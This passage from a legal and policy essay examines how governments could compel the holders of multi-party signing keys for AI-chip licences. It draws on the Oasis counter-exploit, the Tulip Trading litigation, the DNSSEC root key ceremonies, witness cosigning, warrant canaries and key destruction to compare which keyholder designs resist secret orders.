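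Forced refusals are the hardest to detect, because a holder can always claim it had its own reasons. Under the approach in *Bank Melli*, if there were evidence of a foreign order, the holder would have to prove that it had refused for another reason, such as a failed safety review. A written record of each decision would make that easier to prove.

The law would need a faster reporting procedure that gives holders an answer within a day or two. It should also allow a holder to warn its fellow signatories, and it should penalize holders that do not report. A foreign court could still enforce its gag order against a holder with assets in that court's territory, so the law would give full protection only within the country that enacted it.

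*Rogers* suggests that a stronger measure than a larger fine would be to let a national authority lock a holder's signing device as soon as a foreign order arrived. In that case, the Swiss authorities had taken control of the papers, so the company could show that it was unable to produce them. A court could still punish a holder that had arranged the lock to avoid obeying, but one that had acted in good faith would have a better excuse than the risk of prosecution alone.

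But locking the device also stops the holder from signing legitimate licences. A foreign state that wanted to stop the chips could trigger the locks by sending orders to three holders. The law would therefore have to let the authority choose between locking the device and protecting the holder's freedom to sign.

Any such power would also give the home government more control over the key. A French statute could help the foundation refuse a US order, but not a French one.

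## Oasis: a court order to the joint holders of a key

Nobody has built a chip licence that needs several signatures, so no court has ordered keyholders to sign one. The closest case involves cryptocurrency. In February 2023 the High Court of England and Wales ordered the operators of Oasis, a financial application, to recover stolen assets. Twelve people or devices held keys to the application's software, and any four together could change it. The same day, the operators used those keys to move assets worth about $220 million out of a user's accounts.

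### The theft and the vaults

In February 2022 an attacker took about 120,000 ether, then worth $325 million, from Wormhole, a service that moves assets between blockchains. Jump Crypto, a trading firm in Chicago that had helped develop Wormhole, replaced the money, according to Blockworks' *Jump Crypto Just Counter-Exploited the Wormhole Hacker for $140 Million* (2023). The attacker kept the ether, even though Wormhole offered $10 million for its return.

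A year later the attacker put much of it into two "vaults" through Oasis. A vault's owner locks up assets as security to borrow DAI, a currency designed to be worth one dollar. The vaults ran on a separate system called Maker. Oasis provided a way to use them, along with optional software that closed a vault automatically if prices fell too far. In *Jump Executes Counter Exploit Against Wormhole Exploiter*, Smith found from the transaction record that the attacker switched this protection on nine minutes after opening the larger vault. Switching it on gave an Oasis program permission to act on the vault.

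That program was a smart contract, which is software that runs on a blockchain. Developers often publish smart contracts that nobody can alter, but Oasis had made its own replaceable. A registry listed which program did each job, and a multisignature wallet with a 4-of-12 threshold controlled the registry, so any four of the twelve keys were enough to substitute another program. White thinks the keyholders were probably all employees of Oazo, the company that ran Oasis (*The Oasis "counter-hack" and the centralization of defi*).

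### The order of 21 February

Oasis said a group of friendly hackers approached it on 16 February and showed it how to retrieve the assets. Five days later it received a High Court order to take "all necessary steps" to retrieve them. It carried out the order with its own multisignature wallet and "a court authorised third party", which it did not name. Smith thinks the third party was Jump, because wallets that several analytics firms attribute to Jump paid off the attacker's loans. Jump declined to comment.

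Oasis did not publish the order, so its legal basis is uncertain. The High Court's general power to grant injunctions would be wide enough to support it. In *COPA v Wright*, another cryptocurrency dispute, Mellor (2024) explained that only statute limits this power, although judges must use it in a principled way. Judges can also grant new kinds of injunction when justice requires it.

Unlike the British surveillance notices, injunctions are available to private claimants, and the recipient does not have to be a telecommunications operator. The British institute in the five-keyholder example could therefore receive one even if it fell outside the Investigatory Powers Act. But the claimant needs a legal right for the court to protect, such as ownership of stolen property.

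### How the signers moved the assets

Smith and the security company BlockSec (2023) reconstructed the operation from public blockchain records:

1. Four keyholders signed a transaction that added a new wallet to their group. It stayed in the group for 1 hour and 53 minutes.
2. The group requested the removal of the waiting period for software changes, which was normally 30 minutes. The request was itself subject to the waiting period.
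3. In a single transaction, the group then cut the waiting period to zero, put two new programs in the registry and gave itself the exclusive right to operate the automation software.
4. In the same transaction, it told the automation software to close the attacker's larger vault. One of the new programs instead opened a fresh vault, moved the assets and the debt into it, and gave it to the group. The other new program falsely confirmed that everything was in order. The group did the same with the smaller vault.
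5. Before the transaction ended, the group restored the original programs and the waiting period.
6. The group passed the new vaults to an outside wallet. A wallet attributed to Jump supplied 80 million DAI, and 78.3 million of it paid off the attacker's loans. That released the assets, which went to a wallet that Smith thinks Jump controlled.

The vaults held 120,695 units of one token backed by ether and 3,214 of another. After the loan repayment, the recovery was worth about $140 million. White calculates that the tokens could have bought 137,537 ether, about 17,500 more than the attacker stole, but she does not subtract the loans, which were worth roughly 49,000 ether at the same prices.

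The holders used their keys to admit a new signer and to change the system, and nobody had to hand over a private key. The new signer's wallet could supply only one of the four signatures needed for the main transaction, so at least three of the original holders must have approved that transaction too.

Apple had refused to write software that would defeat the protection on a single iPhone, but the Oasis signers did something similar to two vaults. The change was narrowly targeted because their altered programs were in the registry only during one transaction. But the signers could have used the same four signatures to replace the programs for every customer who used the automation software.

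### What made the order effective

The court could find the signers. Blockworks' *Wormhole Counter-exploit Forces Scrutiny of Multisigs in DeFi* describes them as a known group and quotes Smith as saying that Oasis had its headquarters in Britain. If White is right that the signers all worked for one company, a single order to that company was enough. The threshold protected Oasis against a rogue employee or a stolen key, but not against an instruction from the employer. Blocking the transaction would have required nine of the twelve holders to refuse.

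The order also depended on the upgrade path, the built-in means of replacing the software. MakerDAO, the organisation behind the vault system, said the transfer had not involved its smart contracts or instructions, according to ChainCatcher's *MakerDAO* (2023). The signers did not have to alter Maker, because the attacker had already authorised the Oasis software to act on the vaults and the signers could change what that software did. If the attacker had left the automatic protection off, their signatures would have given no access to the vaults. The signatures would also have been useless against software with no upgrade path, such as the trading contracts of Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange.

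Oasis had included the waiting period so that users could react to a harmful change. But the people it was meant to restrain could remove it with the same four signatures, so users had at most half an hour's warning. Blockworks' researchers noticed the transfer three days later, and Oasis issued its statement only after they published their findings.

Finally, the holders do not seem to have contested the order. White infers this because only five days, including a weekend, passed between the hackers' approach and the recovery. White suspects that Oasis wanted an order as cover for something its users would dislike. Smith found that someone put money into the new signer's wallet on 20 February, the day before Oasis received the order. This suggests that whoever controlled the wallet expected to need it, but it does not show who proposed going to court.

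Oasis said the recovery was "only possible due to a previously unknown vulnerability" in its administrators' access (quoted in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Oasis rewrites the rules for Jump Crypto*). BlockSec disagreed, because each important step used a power that the wallet was designed to have. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Automation Consultancy Smart Contracts* (2022), an audit that Oazo had commissioned eleven months earlier, supports BlockSec. It lists the owner's powers to replace programs and change the waiting period, and describes the owners as "trusted entities". The hackers may have been the first to see how to combine these powers to take over a vault, but the audit had already documented the powers.

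### Lawful recovery or proof of control?

The order is easy to defend because a thief had taken the ether, the transaction record showed where it had gone, and a court authorised its recovery. Banks routinely reverse fraudulent payments, and the use of a blockchain is not an obvious reason to let a thief keep the proceeds. Smith told Blockworks that people "are not immune to regulation just because they build on blockchain rails".

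White acknowledges that most people were glad to see the assets recovered, but argues that the case exposed a false promise. People who use blockchains accept slow, expensive and irreversible transactions in return for a system in which nobody can interfere. Oasis users accepted these drawbacks, but four people could still interfere. A wealthy firm could get a court to compel those four to act, while an ordinary victim of theft probably could not. White also warns that other governments might apply the same pressure for worse reasons.

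One can approve of this order and still accept White's criticism of the design. The signatures would have worked just as well if the court had been wrong about who owned the assets, or if a criminal had forced the holders to sign.

A more recent case shows that using such a power can attract further legal demands. In April 2026 thieves moved about 30,766 ether, worth $71 million, to Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. According to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), Arbitrum's Security Council, which has emergency powers over the network, took control of the ether by upgrading a contract. The council meant to help the victims. But lawyers for people with a 2015 court judgment against North Korea then tried to claim the ether as North Korean property, according to ForkLog (2026).

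A court order stopped Arbitrum's governing organisation from moving the ether. The court later allowed a transfer to the lending company Aave, provided Aave obeyed the same restraint, according to The Defiant's *Court greenlights Arbitrum DAO vote to move USD71M in recovered Kelp ETH*. The court did not decide whether the holders of the judgment could take the ether. Keyholders who intervene once, even for a good reason, show every later claimant that they can do it again.

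### Can developers owe a duty to release code?

The Oasis signers were under a court order. In a case decided less than three weeks earlier, the Court of Appeal considered whether software developers might have a duty to restore someone's access even before a court orders them to. Tulip Trading, a Seychelles company associated with the computer scientist Craig Wright, claimed to own bitcoin worth about $4 billion and to have lost the private keys in a hack. It sued the developers of several bitcoin networks to make them release a software patch that would move the coins to an address it controlled.

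Tulip argued that the developers were fiduciaries, people who must act loyally in someone else's interests, as a trustee does. A High Court judge rejected the claim in 2022 without a trial, but the Court of Appeal revived it. Birss (2023), in *Tulip v van der Laan*, set out an argument that might succeed:

- The developers hold the passwords to the official code, so they decide on behalf of all the owners whether to change it.
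- Nobody else can put a correction into that code, so the owners have arguably entrusted their property to the developers.
- The developers may therefore have a duty to fix faults, as well as a duty not to exploit their position.
- That duty might extend to releasing code that returns stolen coins, once a court has decided who owns them.

Birss accepted that recognising the duty would be a significant development of the law. The court held only that the claim deserved a trial, and did not decide whether the duty existed.

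The developers replied that they had nothing like the control Tulip alleged. They said they belonged to a large, changing group with no formal structure. They also said miners, whose computers confirm bitcoin transactions, would refuse to run the patch, and that the network might split in two. Tulip answered that miners who rejected an update would lose money because most users would no longer recognise their work. Birss left this dispute for the trial.

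The trial never took place. Mellor (2023), in *Tulip Trading Ltd v Bitcoin Association for BSV*, wrote that by October 2023 Tulip had settled with one defendant, a bitcoin association, and that the remaining defendants were all individuals. In March 2024 Mellor ruled in a related case that Wright was not Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of bitcoin. Tulip dropped its claim on 16 April, a few days before it had to disclose its documents. In July Mellor wrote that a trial would very probably have found the claim fraudulent. No court has decided whether developers owe the duty that Birss described.

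Answering even a bad claim was a heavy burden for the developers. Two of them, both living outside Britain, spent nearly three years defending themselves, although the currency they worked on did not exist when the alleged hack happened. A foundation or university that agrees to hold a chip key would need insurance, or a promise from its partners to pay its legal costs.

The owner of a governed chip could try Tulip's argument against keyholders who refused to renew a licence. It would probably fail, because the keyholders' job is to decide independently whether the chip should run, and that is hard to square with loyalty to the chip's owner. The argument fits a firmware maker better. If a fault locked a customer's chips and only the maker could sign the fix, the customer would depend on the maker much as Tulip said it depended on the developers.

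The developers' best practical defence would also be weaker for chips. Miners might refuse a patch they thought would damage bitcoin, but a chip owner would gladly install firmware that removed an unwanted lock.

### How far the comparison extends to AI chips

The High Court had a relatively easy question in the Oasis case because the assets had been stolen. A dispute over a chip licence might instead concern whether a computation is too dangerous to run, which property law does little to settle. The government might also be the party seeking the signature, under a national security statute.

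Where the keyholders are also matters. The Oasis signers may all have worked for one British company, but only one holder in the five-keyholder example is in Britain.

The Oasis signers also had to act only once, since nobody could reverse the transfer, whereas chip licences need renewing. Their transactions appeared on a public blockchain, where outsiders could reconstruct them within days, while a forced signature on a licence might stay secret.

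An upgrade path could remove the need for repeated orders if the chips let any three of the five holders change the list of signatories. A state that compelled three holders once could make them add three new signatories under its control. The scheme would then be 3-of-8, and the state's signatories could issue every later licence. The original five could not prevent this even if they all refused to sign, because blocking a licence would take six refusals.

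## Which keyholder designs withstand a secret order

The main laws that compel cooperation compare as follows:

| Law | Whom it covers | What it can demand, and why | Gag | Cost of refusal | Does a challenge suspend it? | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK technical capability notice | Postal and telecommunications operators | Decryption, access or redesign, so that surveillance warrants work | Yes | Injunction, then up to 2 years in prison for contempt | Yes during a review, but not automatically in the tribunal | Foreign operators serving the UK, with limits on enforcement |
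| UK national security notice | Telecommunications operators in the UK | Any steps a minister considers necessary for national security, unless they need a warrant | Yes | The same | The same | No |
| UK key disclosure notice | Anyone who has the key | Readable data or the key, mostly for security and crime. Signature-only keys are exempt | If the notice includes one | Up to 2 years in prison, or 5 in some cases | No | Mainly people in the UK |
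| US Section 702 directive | Communications providers and many firms with access to their equipment | Help in acquiring foreign intelligence | Yes | Contempt, after a court order to comply | No | Affiliates and agents, though hard to enforce |
| US All Writs Act order | Anyone closely enough connected to a case | Help with a warrant, perhaps including signed software | If the court seals the case | Contempt | Only if a court agrees | Holders with a presence or assets in the US |
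| US Defense Production Act order | Any person or organisation | Goods and services for national defence | No | Up to 1 year in prison and $10,000 | Only if a court agrees | No |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Every organisation and citizen | Help with "intelligence work", which the law does not define | Yes | 15 days' detention, or up to 3 years in prison for serious obstruction | No | Perhaps subsidiaries and citizens abroad |
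| Australian assistance and capability notices | Technology companies with a user in Australia | Listed kinds of help for law enforcement and security, without a systemic weakness | Yes | Civil penalty of A$10 million or more | Only if a court agrees | Yes, with a defence if complying abroad would break local law |

Only the two British notices to operators let a holder suspend the duty by asking for a review. Under the other laws, a holder that objects must usually obey or risk punishment until a court intervenes. None of the gag provisions allows a holder to tell its fellow signatories, so a shared system cannot rely on holders to warn one another.

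The laws differ most in purpose. Surveillance laws suit a demand for a decryption key, because using the key produces information, but they fit a chip licence badly, because it only lets a machine run. A government that wants to make chips run or stop would do better to rely on the British national security notice, the Defense Production Act or China's broad duties to help its security services. Of these, only the Defense Production Act normally lets the keyholder disclose the order.

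### Counting the holders a state can reach

If one or more states acting together can compel r keyholders in a k-of-n scheme, they can force an approval if r is at least k, and block one if r is at least n − k + 1. Aarne and Petrie put the blocking share at n − k votes, which is one too few. In a 3-of-5 scheme, for example, if two holders refuse, the other three can still sign.

The running example is a 3-of-5 scheme, so both numbers are three. For comparison, suppose the five holders recruit four more, in Brazil, India, Japan and Switzerland, and raise the threshold to five. In this 5-of-9 scheme, both numbers are five.

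| States acting together | Holders reached | 3-of-5 | 5-of-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | Can neither force nor block | Can neither force nor block |
| United States and United Kingdom | 3 | Can do both | Can neither force nor block |
| United States, United Kingdom and Australia | 4 | Can do both | Can neither force nor block |
| The same three and France | 5 | Can do both | Can do both |

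The counts are correct only if each state has a law that fits the demand. Australia's notices are better suited to ordering a keyholder to sign than to refuse, so the three English-speaking states might obtain four signatures but only three refusals. Three refusals would still block an action in the 3-of-5 scheme.

A scheme needs at least nine holders to resist a group of governments that can compel four of them. In general, if k of n holders must approve a licence and the group can compel r of them, k must be at least r + 1 to prevent forced approvals. To prevent blocking, n − k must be at least r, so that blocking takes at least r + 1 refusals. Together these conditions require at least 2r + 1 holders. Raising the threshold without adding holders makes approvals harder to force but easier to block. In a 4-of-5 scheme, Washington and London together could no longer force a licence, but Washington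 alone could block every one.

A holder's address does not reliably show which governments can compel it. If the French foundation keeps its endowment in New York, the United States may be able to compel three of the original five holders without an ally's help. If the Swiss holder in the larger scheme is a subsidiary of an American company, the three English-speaking states can compel five of the nine. The holders would have to check each other's owners, bank accounts and staff before joining, and again every year or so.

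A threshold stops a demand for signatures or for the keys themselves if the state can't reach the k holders it needs. It doesn't stop a demand to change the system if one company can make the change alone, for example because the chips accept any firmware the maker signs. No threshold prevents a state from seizing the data centre and replacing the chips with unlocked ones.

### Why independence matters

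A holder within a state's reach may still refuse, and one beyond its reach may give in to a request. Suppose the threshold is three of five holders, and each independently has a 30% chance of giving in. There are ten ways to choose three holders out of five, so the chance that exactly three give in is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7², or 13.2%. Adding the chances of four (2.8%) and five (0.2%) gives about 16%, just over half the 30% risk of relying on a single holder.

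If each holder has a 60% chance of giving in, the same calculation gives about 68%, so the state is more likely to succeed against the group than against one holder. A larger scheme increases both effects. In a 5-of-9 scheme, a 30% risk per holder becomes about 10%, and a 60% risk becomes about 73%. Adding holders therefore helps only if most of them would resist.

The calculation also fails if the holders' decisions are connected. If the two American holders always give the same answer, because the same officials press them under the same law, the 16% rises to about 22%. If all four holders in the English-speaking states give the same answer, it rises to 30%, and the threshold gives no more protection than a single holder would.

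Allied governments share intelligence and can ask each other for favours. A British minister who would not otherwise order the institute to sign might do so if the US government asked. Allies sometimes disagree, as when the US government took Apple's side against Britain in 2025, but a designer can't rely on that.

A shared employer is worse, because one order can reach everyone who works for it, as probably happened with Oasis. A common funder or a cloud company that stores several shares could create the same weakness. Similarly, Aarne and Petrie write that a state that divided its votes among several independent representatives would have an incentive to make them vote as a bloc.

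A chip could instead require signatures from different groups of keyholders, such as at least one from outside the English-speaking alliance. In the 3-of-5 scheme, this would stop the four allied holders from issuing a licence by themselves, but it would also give the French foundation, and so the French government, a veto over every licence. The chip would also have to verify which groups had signed. An ordinary FROST signature does not include this information, so each group would need a separate key.

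### The internet's root key

Keyholders from many countries already help to protect the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so a computer can check whether an answer is genuine. The chain of signatures begins with a single root key, which the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) manages. ICANN, a Californian nonprofit, and its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) are responsible for IANA's functions.

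The private key is kept in hardware security modules in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Staff normally hold a public ceremony every three months to sign the keys that the root will use next. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, activating a module takes three of its seven smart cards. Each card is assigned to a volunteer from the internet's technical community who does not work for IANA.

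The root key looks safe from the United States if we count how many of its holders are American. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists seven cardholders for the Virginia site, one each from Australia, Chile, the Czech Republic, Sri Lanka, Sweden, the United States and Zimbabwe. The seven for California include no Americans. The US government would need three holders at one site to force a signature. It would need five at each site to block a signature, because either site can sign without the other.

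But the volunteers' cards stay in deposit boxes in a safe at the site, according to slides from RIPE (2020), a forum for network operators. Each volunteer takes away only the mechanical key to a box, and designated staff open the safes.

Events in 2020 showed that staff could reach the equipment without the usual procedure. Davies reports in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that a safe's lock failed in February and drilling it open took about 20 hours over two days. Then the pandemic stopped most travel. In *The Best Laid Plans…*, Damas, one of the volunteers at the time, describes a plan for staff, possibly with a locksmith, to force open the deposit boxes while the volunteers watched remotely. In the end, four volunteers passed their credentials to staff, who acted for them.

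An American order could therefore go to ICANN or PTI, which could use the key without any foreign volunteer's help. The order would defeat the design if it demanded that they use the key, and perhaps also if it demanded that they hand over a module. Auditors and remote viewers might notice if staff obeyed during a public ceremony, but they would be less likely to notice a secret visit between ceremonies. No government is known to have given such an order.

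The location also lets the United States block signatures by refusing to let the volunteers into the country. Michaelson (2025), a cardholder for the Virginia site, raised this danger in *A response to “Second IANA Naming Function Review Team (IFR2) Initial Report”*, asking ICANN to review whether it should keep a signing module abroad and suggesting Geneva or Singapore. Hawker (2025) called for a similar move in *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System*.

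ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) is an obstacle because it requires PTI to work in the United States and keep all its primary operations and systems there. According to ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025), the review team decided that the location of the modules was outside its remit and promised to pass the comment on. Branscombe's *Key change* (2026) includes a photograph of that August's ceremony, which again took place in El Segundo.

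Davies, who runs PTI, points out that each additional site costs money and must be defended. If ceremonies rotated among more sites, each site would also stand idle for longer, giving an intruder more time to tamper with it. Replacing one American site with a foreign one, which Michaelson would prefer, avoids most of these problems.

The holders of a chip licence should each keep their signing devices in their own country, as the five in the running example do. Otherwise the state where the devices are kept may need to compel only the owner of the premises, not the holders.

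### Signatures that count only once they are public

Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, propose another protection for the root key. Everyone willing among the operators of top-level domains such as .org, more than 1,000 of them at the time, could countersign whatever the root key signs. Their method, CoSi, works for any organisation that issues signatures:

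1. The organisation publishes its own public key and those of a large group of independent witnesses.
2. Before it issues a signed statement, it sends the statement to the witnesses.
3. Each witness makes some simple checks, can record the statement in a public log, and signs it.
4. CoSi combines the witnesses' signatures into one short signature and notes which witnesses were missing.
5. The machine that receives the statement rejects it unless enough witnesses have signed. It can check this offline.

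The aim is to prevent anyone from secretly using a stolen or forced signature. Today's web browsers rely on a weaker system, in which companies called certificate authorities issue certificates vouching for websites, and public logs record those certificates. Syta and colleagues calculated that an attacker could get a false certificate past the Chrome browser by coercing the operators of only three servers, one belonging to a certificate authority and two that keep logs. The attacker could then hide the false certificate by cutting the victim's computer off from the logs the attacker doesn't control.

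With CoSi, the attacker would also need many witnesses. In tests with a simulated delay of 200 milliseconds between machines, just over 8,000 witnesses signed a statement together in about two seconds. Collecting signatures one by one became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses, and a threshold scheme became impractical beyond about 32.

Suppose governed AI chips accept a licence only if it is signed by three keyholders and by 100 of 200 witnesses in many countries. A state that has compelled the three keyholders must still show the licence to the witnesses. To keep the licence secret, the state needs 100 witnesses who will sign without publishing it, and any honest witness it approaches can expose the licence. Copying the keyholders' keys would not help, because the chips would still require the witnesses' signatures.

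This design exposes an order but does not stop it. It could also reveal the secret extension of old rules that worries Aarne and Petrie, because the witnesses could compare the two conflicting statements. They could similarly notice a second version of a firmware update that the maker had signed for a single customer.

The public would see only limited information. A forced signature looks the same as a voluntary one, and a witness that receives only a random number can't tell which chips the number belongs to. Syta and colleagues accept that witnesses won't recognise every bad statement. For the log to be useful, each licence would have to name the cluster and the reason for approval, and the keyholders would have to publish their rules so that outsiders could spot an exception. Companies and armed forces might object to revealing when and where their chips run.

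The witnesses also become another group that a state can pressure. In the example, 101 refusals would block a licence. A state could instead defeat this design by ordering the chip maker to change the system and remove the witness check. Building the check into the circuit would protect chips already sold, but it would also fix the list of witnesses for as long as those chips last. A chip that accepts a new list needs a safe rule for who can change the list.

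### Holders who cannot comply

A company can't meet a demand to hand over or use a key it does not have. Apple's optional encryption for iCloud blocked both kinds of demand, but Britain reportedly responded by ordering Apple to change the system.

A holder with one share of a key is in a weaker position. It can't sign or decrypt alone, but it can contribute its share, and the British key disclosure law covers parts of a decryption key. The holder can argue that one share is useless, but this only delays the state until it finds the other shares.

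Each keyholder could also keep its share of the signing key in a device that signs a licence only if the request includes a certificate from an independent safety reviewer. A holder ordered to skip the review would be unable to obey. The state would then turn to the reviewer, or to whoever can update the device's software, so the holders should require a quorum for updates too.

Similar limits can weaken an order to *refuse*. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips might always permit computation in clusters below a certain size. Some approvals could also be irrevocable, such as permission to run a model that the authorities have already confirmed is safe. If a hospital used such a model, no later order to the keyholders could switch it off.

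The same rule would leave the keyholders powerless if the model turned out to be dangerous, or if a state had forced them to approve it. A single forced approval could therefore do permanent damage. Aarne and Petrie also expect a guaranteed minimum of this kind to be very difficult to build into early chips.

All these limits have to be in place before the order arrives. A keyholder that afterwards removes its ability to comply may be in contempt, and in Britain the government may be able to halt a redesign that a company has only planned.

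### Licences that lapse

An expiring licence limits how long a forced signature is useful. A state must make three holders comply 52 times a year if licences are weekly, but only four times if they are quarterly. Each renewal gives the holders another chance to refuse or go to court.

This protection is weaker if machines do the signing. In a calculation about random numbers, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand security blocks each, and two licences a day for every block. That makes two billion licences a day, far more than people could review, so each keyholder would probably let software sign for every chip on an approved list. One secret order to leave certain chips on the list would then have the same effect as a separate order to sign each of their licences.

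A state might also build up a reserve of chip use, because each licence in Petrie's design adds to the chip's allowance. Unless the circuit caps that allowance, a state that controlled three keyholders for a day could make them sign hundreds of licences for the same chips, which could then run for months if they never lost power.

Petrie and colleagues propose a related rule for firmware, under which a chip stops working unless it receives an update about every three months. They would let the interval change with circumstances. Anyone who can lengthen the interval can weaken the protection, so lengthening it needs at least as many signatures as issuing a licence.

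If a state orders keyholders to sign, licences that lapse shorten the order's effect. They do not help if the state demands the keys, because a state with three shares can renew the licences itself. Lapsing does not stop or expose the order in either case.

Requiring unanimous approval also makes an order to withhold approval much more powerful. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that has secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips. By refusing to approve any update, it could disable its rivals' chips and keep using its own. They suggest letting some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules when they can't all agree on new ones.

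DNSSEC signatures also expire, and in 2020 the root key's managers faced the risk that they might not be able to renew them in time. Murphy (2020), in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*, reported that parts of the internet could fail that July if too few people could attend the next ceremony. Davies writes that the April ceremony therefore produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three.

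That was a sensible response to a pandemic. But chip keyholders who did the same in an emergency would be unable to stop the chips for nine months. A government that could compel them only once would have a strong reason to declare an emergency first.

### Published delays

A system can require a delay before a signed change takes effect. If the holders must announce new firmware or a new list of signatories 30 days in advance, a secret order to make the change becomes visible in time for the remaining holders to warn customers or ask a court to intervene.

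The Oasis signers could remove their own waiting period. Under a better rule, shortening the waiting period would require more signatures than an ordinary change and would take effect only after the full existing period had passed.

The design also needs a way to measure time, because Petrie's security blocks count operations rather than days. The witnesses in a system like CoSi could do this by refusing to countersign a change until it had been in the public log for 30 days.

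A delay suits changes to the rules better than weekly licences, because a chip generates the random number for a licence only when it requests that licence. Urgent security repairs are harder to handle. If the holders can skip the wait by declaring a repair urgent, a state can order them to do so. Without that exception, every chip stays exposed to a known flaw for a month.

A published delay exposes a demand to change the system and postpones the change, but does not prevent it. The delay does not protect against a demand for routine signatures. An earlier order to remove the delay from the next generation of chips would defeat it.

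### Warrant canaries

Every week, before signing any licences, each of the five keyholders could publish a warrant canary stating that it had received no secret order.

At best, a canary exposes an order, and any of the three kinds of demand can defeat it if the holder is too frightened to stop publishing. A gag that bars a holder from revealing that an order exists might also forbid it from deliberately stopping publication. A government could go further and order the holder to keep publishing, which would force it to lie. An American holder could object that this was compelled speech, a question the Apple case left open.

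A holder that publishes a canary every three months could sign about thirteen weekly licences under a secret order before the next statement was due. The holders could instead attach the statement to each licence, so that a forced signature always included a false claim. They should sign the statement with a separate key, because a state that obtained the licence key could otherwise forge the statement too.

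The holders must also agree on what to do when a canary disappears. The cause might be an order, an illness or a broken website. If everyone stopped signing, a state could shut down the chips by sending one secret order to one holder. Suspending only the silent holder would be safer, but it leaves one fewer holder to sign, which makes the system easier to block.

### Resigning or destroying a key

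Levison closed Lavabit after giving up its keys. A keyholder could instead leave before it has to give up anything, by destroying its share. If it does this before any order or investigation begins, no later order can make it sign or hand the share over. If it does so after receiving an order, it risks punishment for contempt or obstruction.

When one holder leaves, it also takes fewer refusals to block a licence. Suppose the British institute destroys its share because it fears an order from London, so the 3-of-5 scheme becomes 3-of-4. A licence still needs three signatures, but two refusals can now block it, so the United States can stop the chips by itself. If a second holder leaves, any one of the remaining three can stop them. If a third leaves, the remaining two can never produce another licence.

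A keyholder that destroys its key can never sign with it again. This can defeat an order to sign or to hand over the key, but it helps a state that wants the chips off. A state can also get around the lost key by ordering a change to the system, if the chip maker can install firmware that ignores the missing keyholder.

Backups that protect a key from accidental loss also prevent a keyholder from reliably destroying its share. Petrie worries that an attacker might delete the signing keys and permanently disable the chips, and recommends keeping several encrypted copies in different places. If a keyholder destroyed its share, a court could order it to retrieve one of these copies. Storing a copy abroad might also expose the share to orders from another country.

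The remaining holders will want to replace anyone who leaves. Some threshold schemes let them divide the same key again among a new group, but a holder that secretly keeps its old share could still combine it with other old shares. If a state may already have collected enough old shares to recover the key, the group needs a new one.

Changing a widely used key is slow even when software can do it. The root key's managers began using a new key on 11 October 2026, after publishing it in January 2025 to give computers time to add it to their trusted keys. They plan to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), an announcement from JPRS, Japan's domain name registry. In Petrie's design the public key is part of the circuit, so keyholders who lost control of the private key would have to wait for the chips to wear out.
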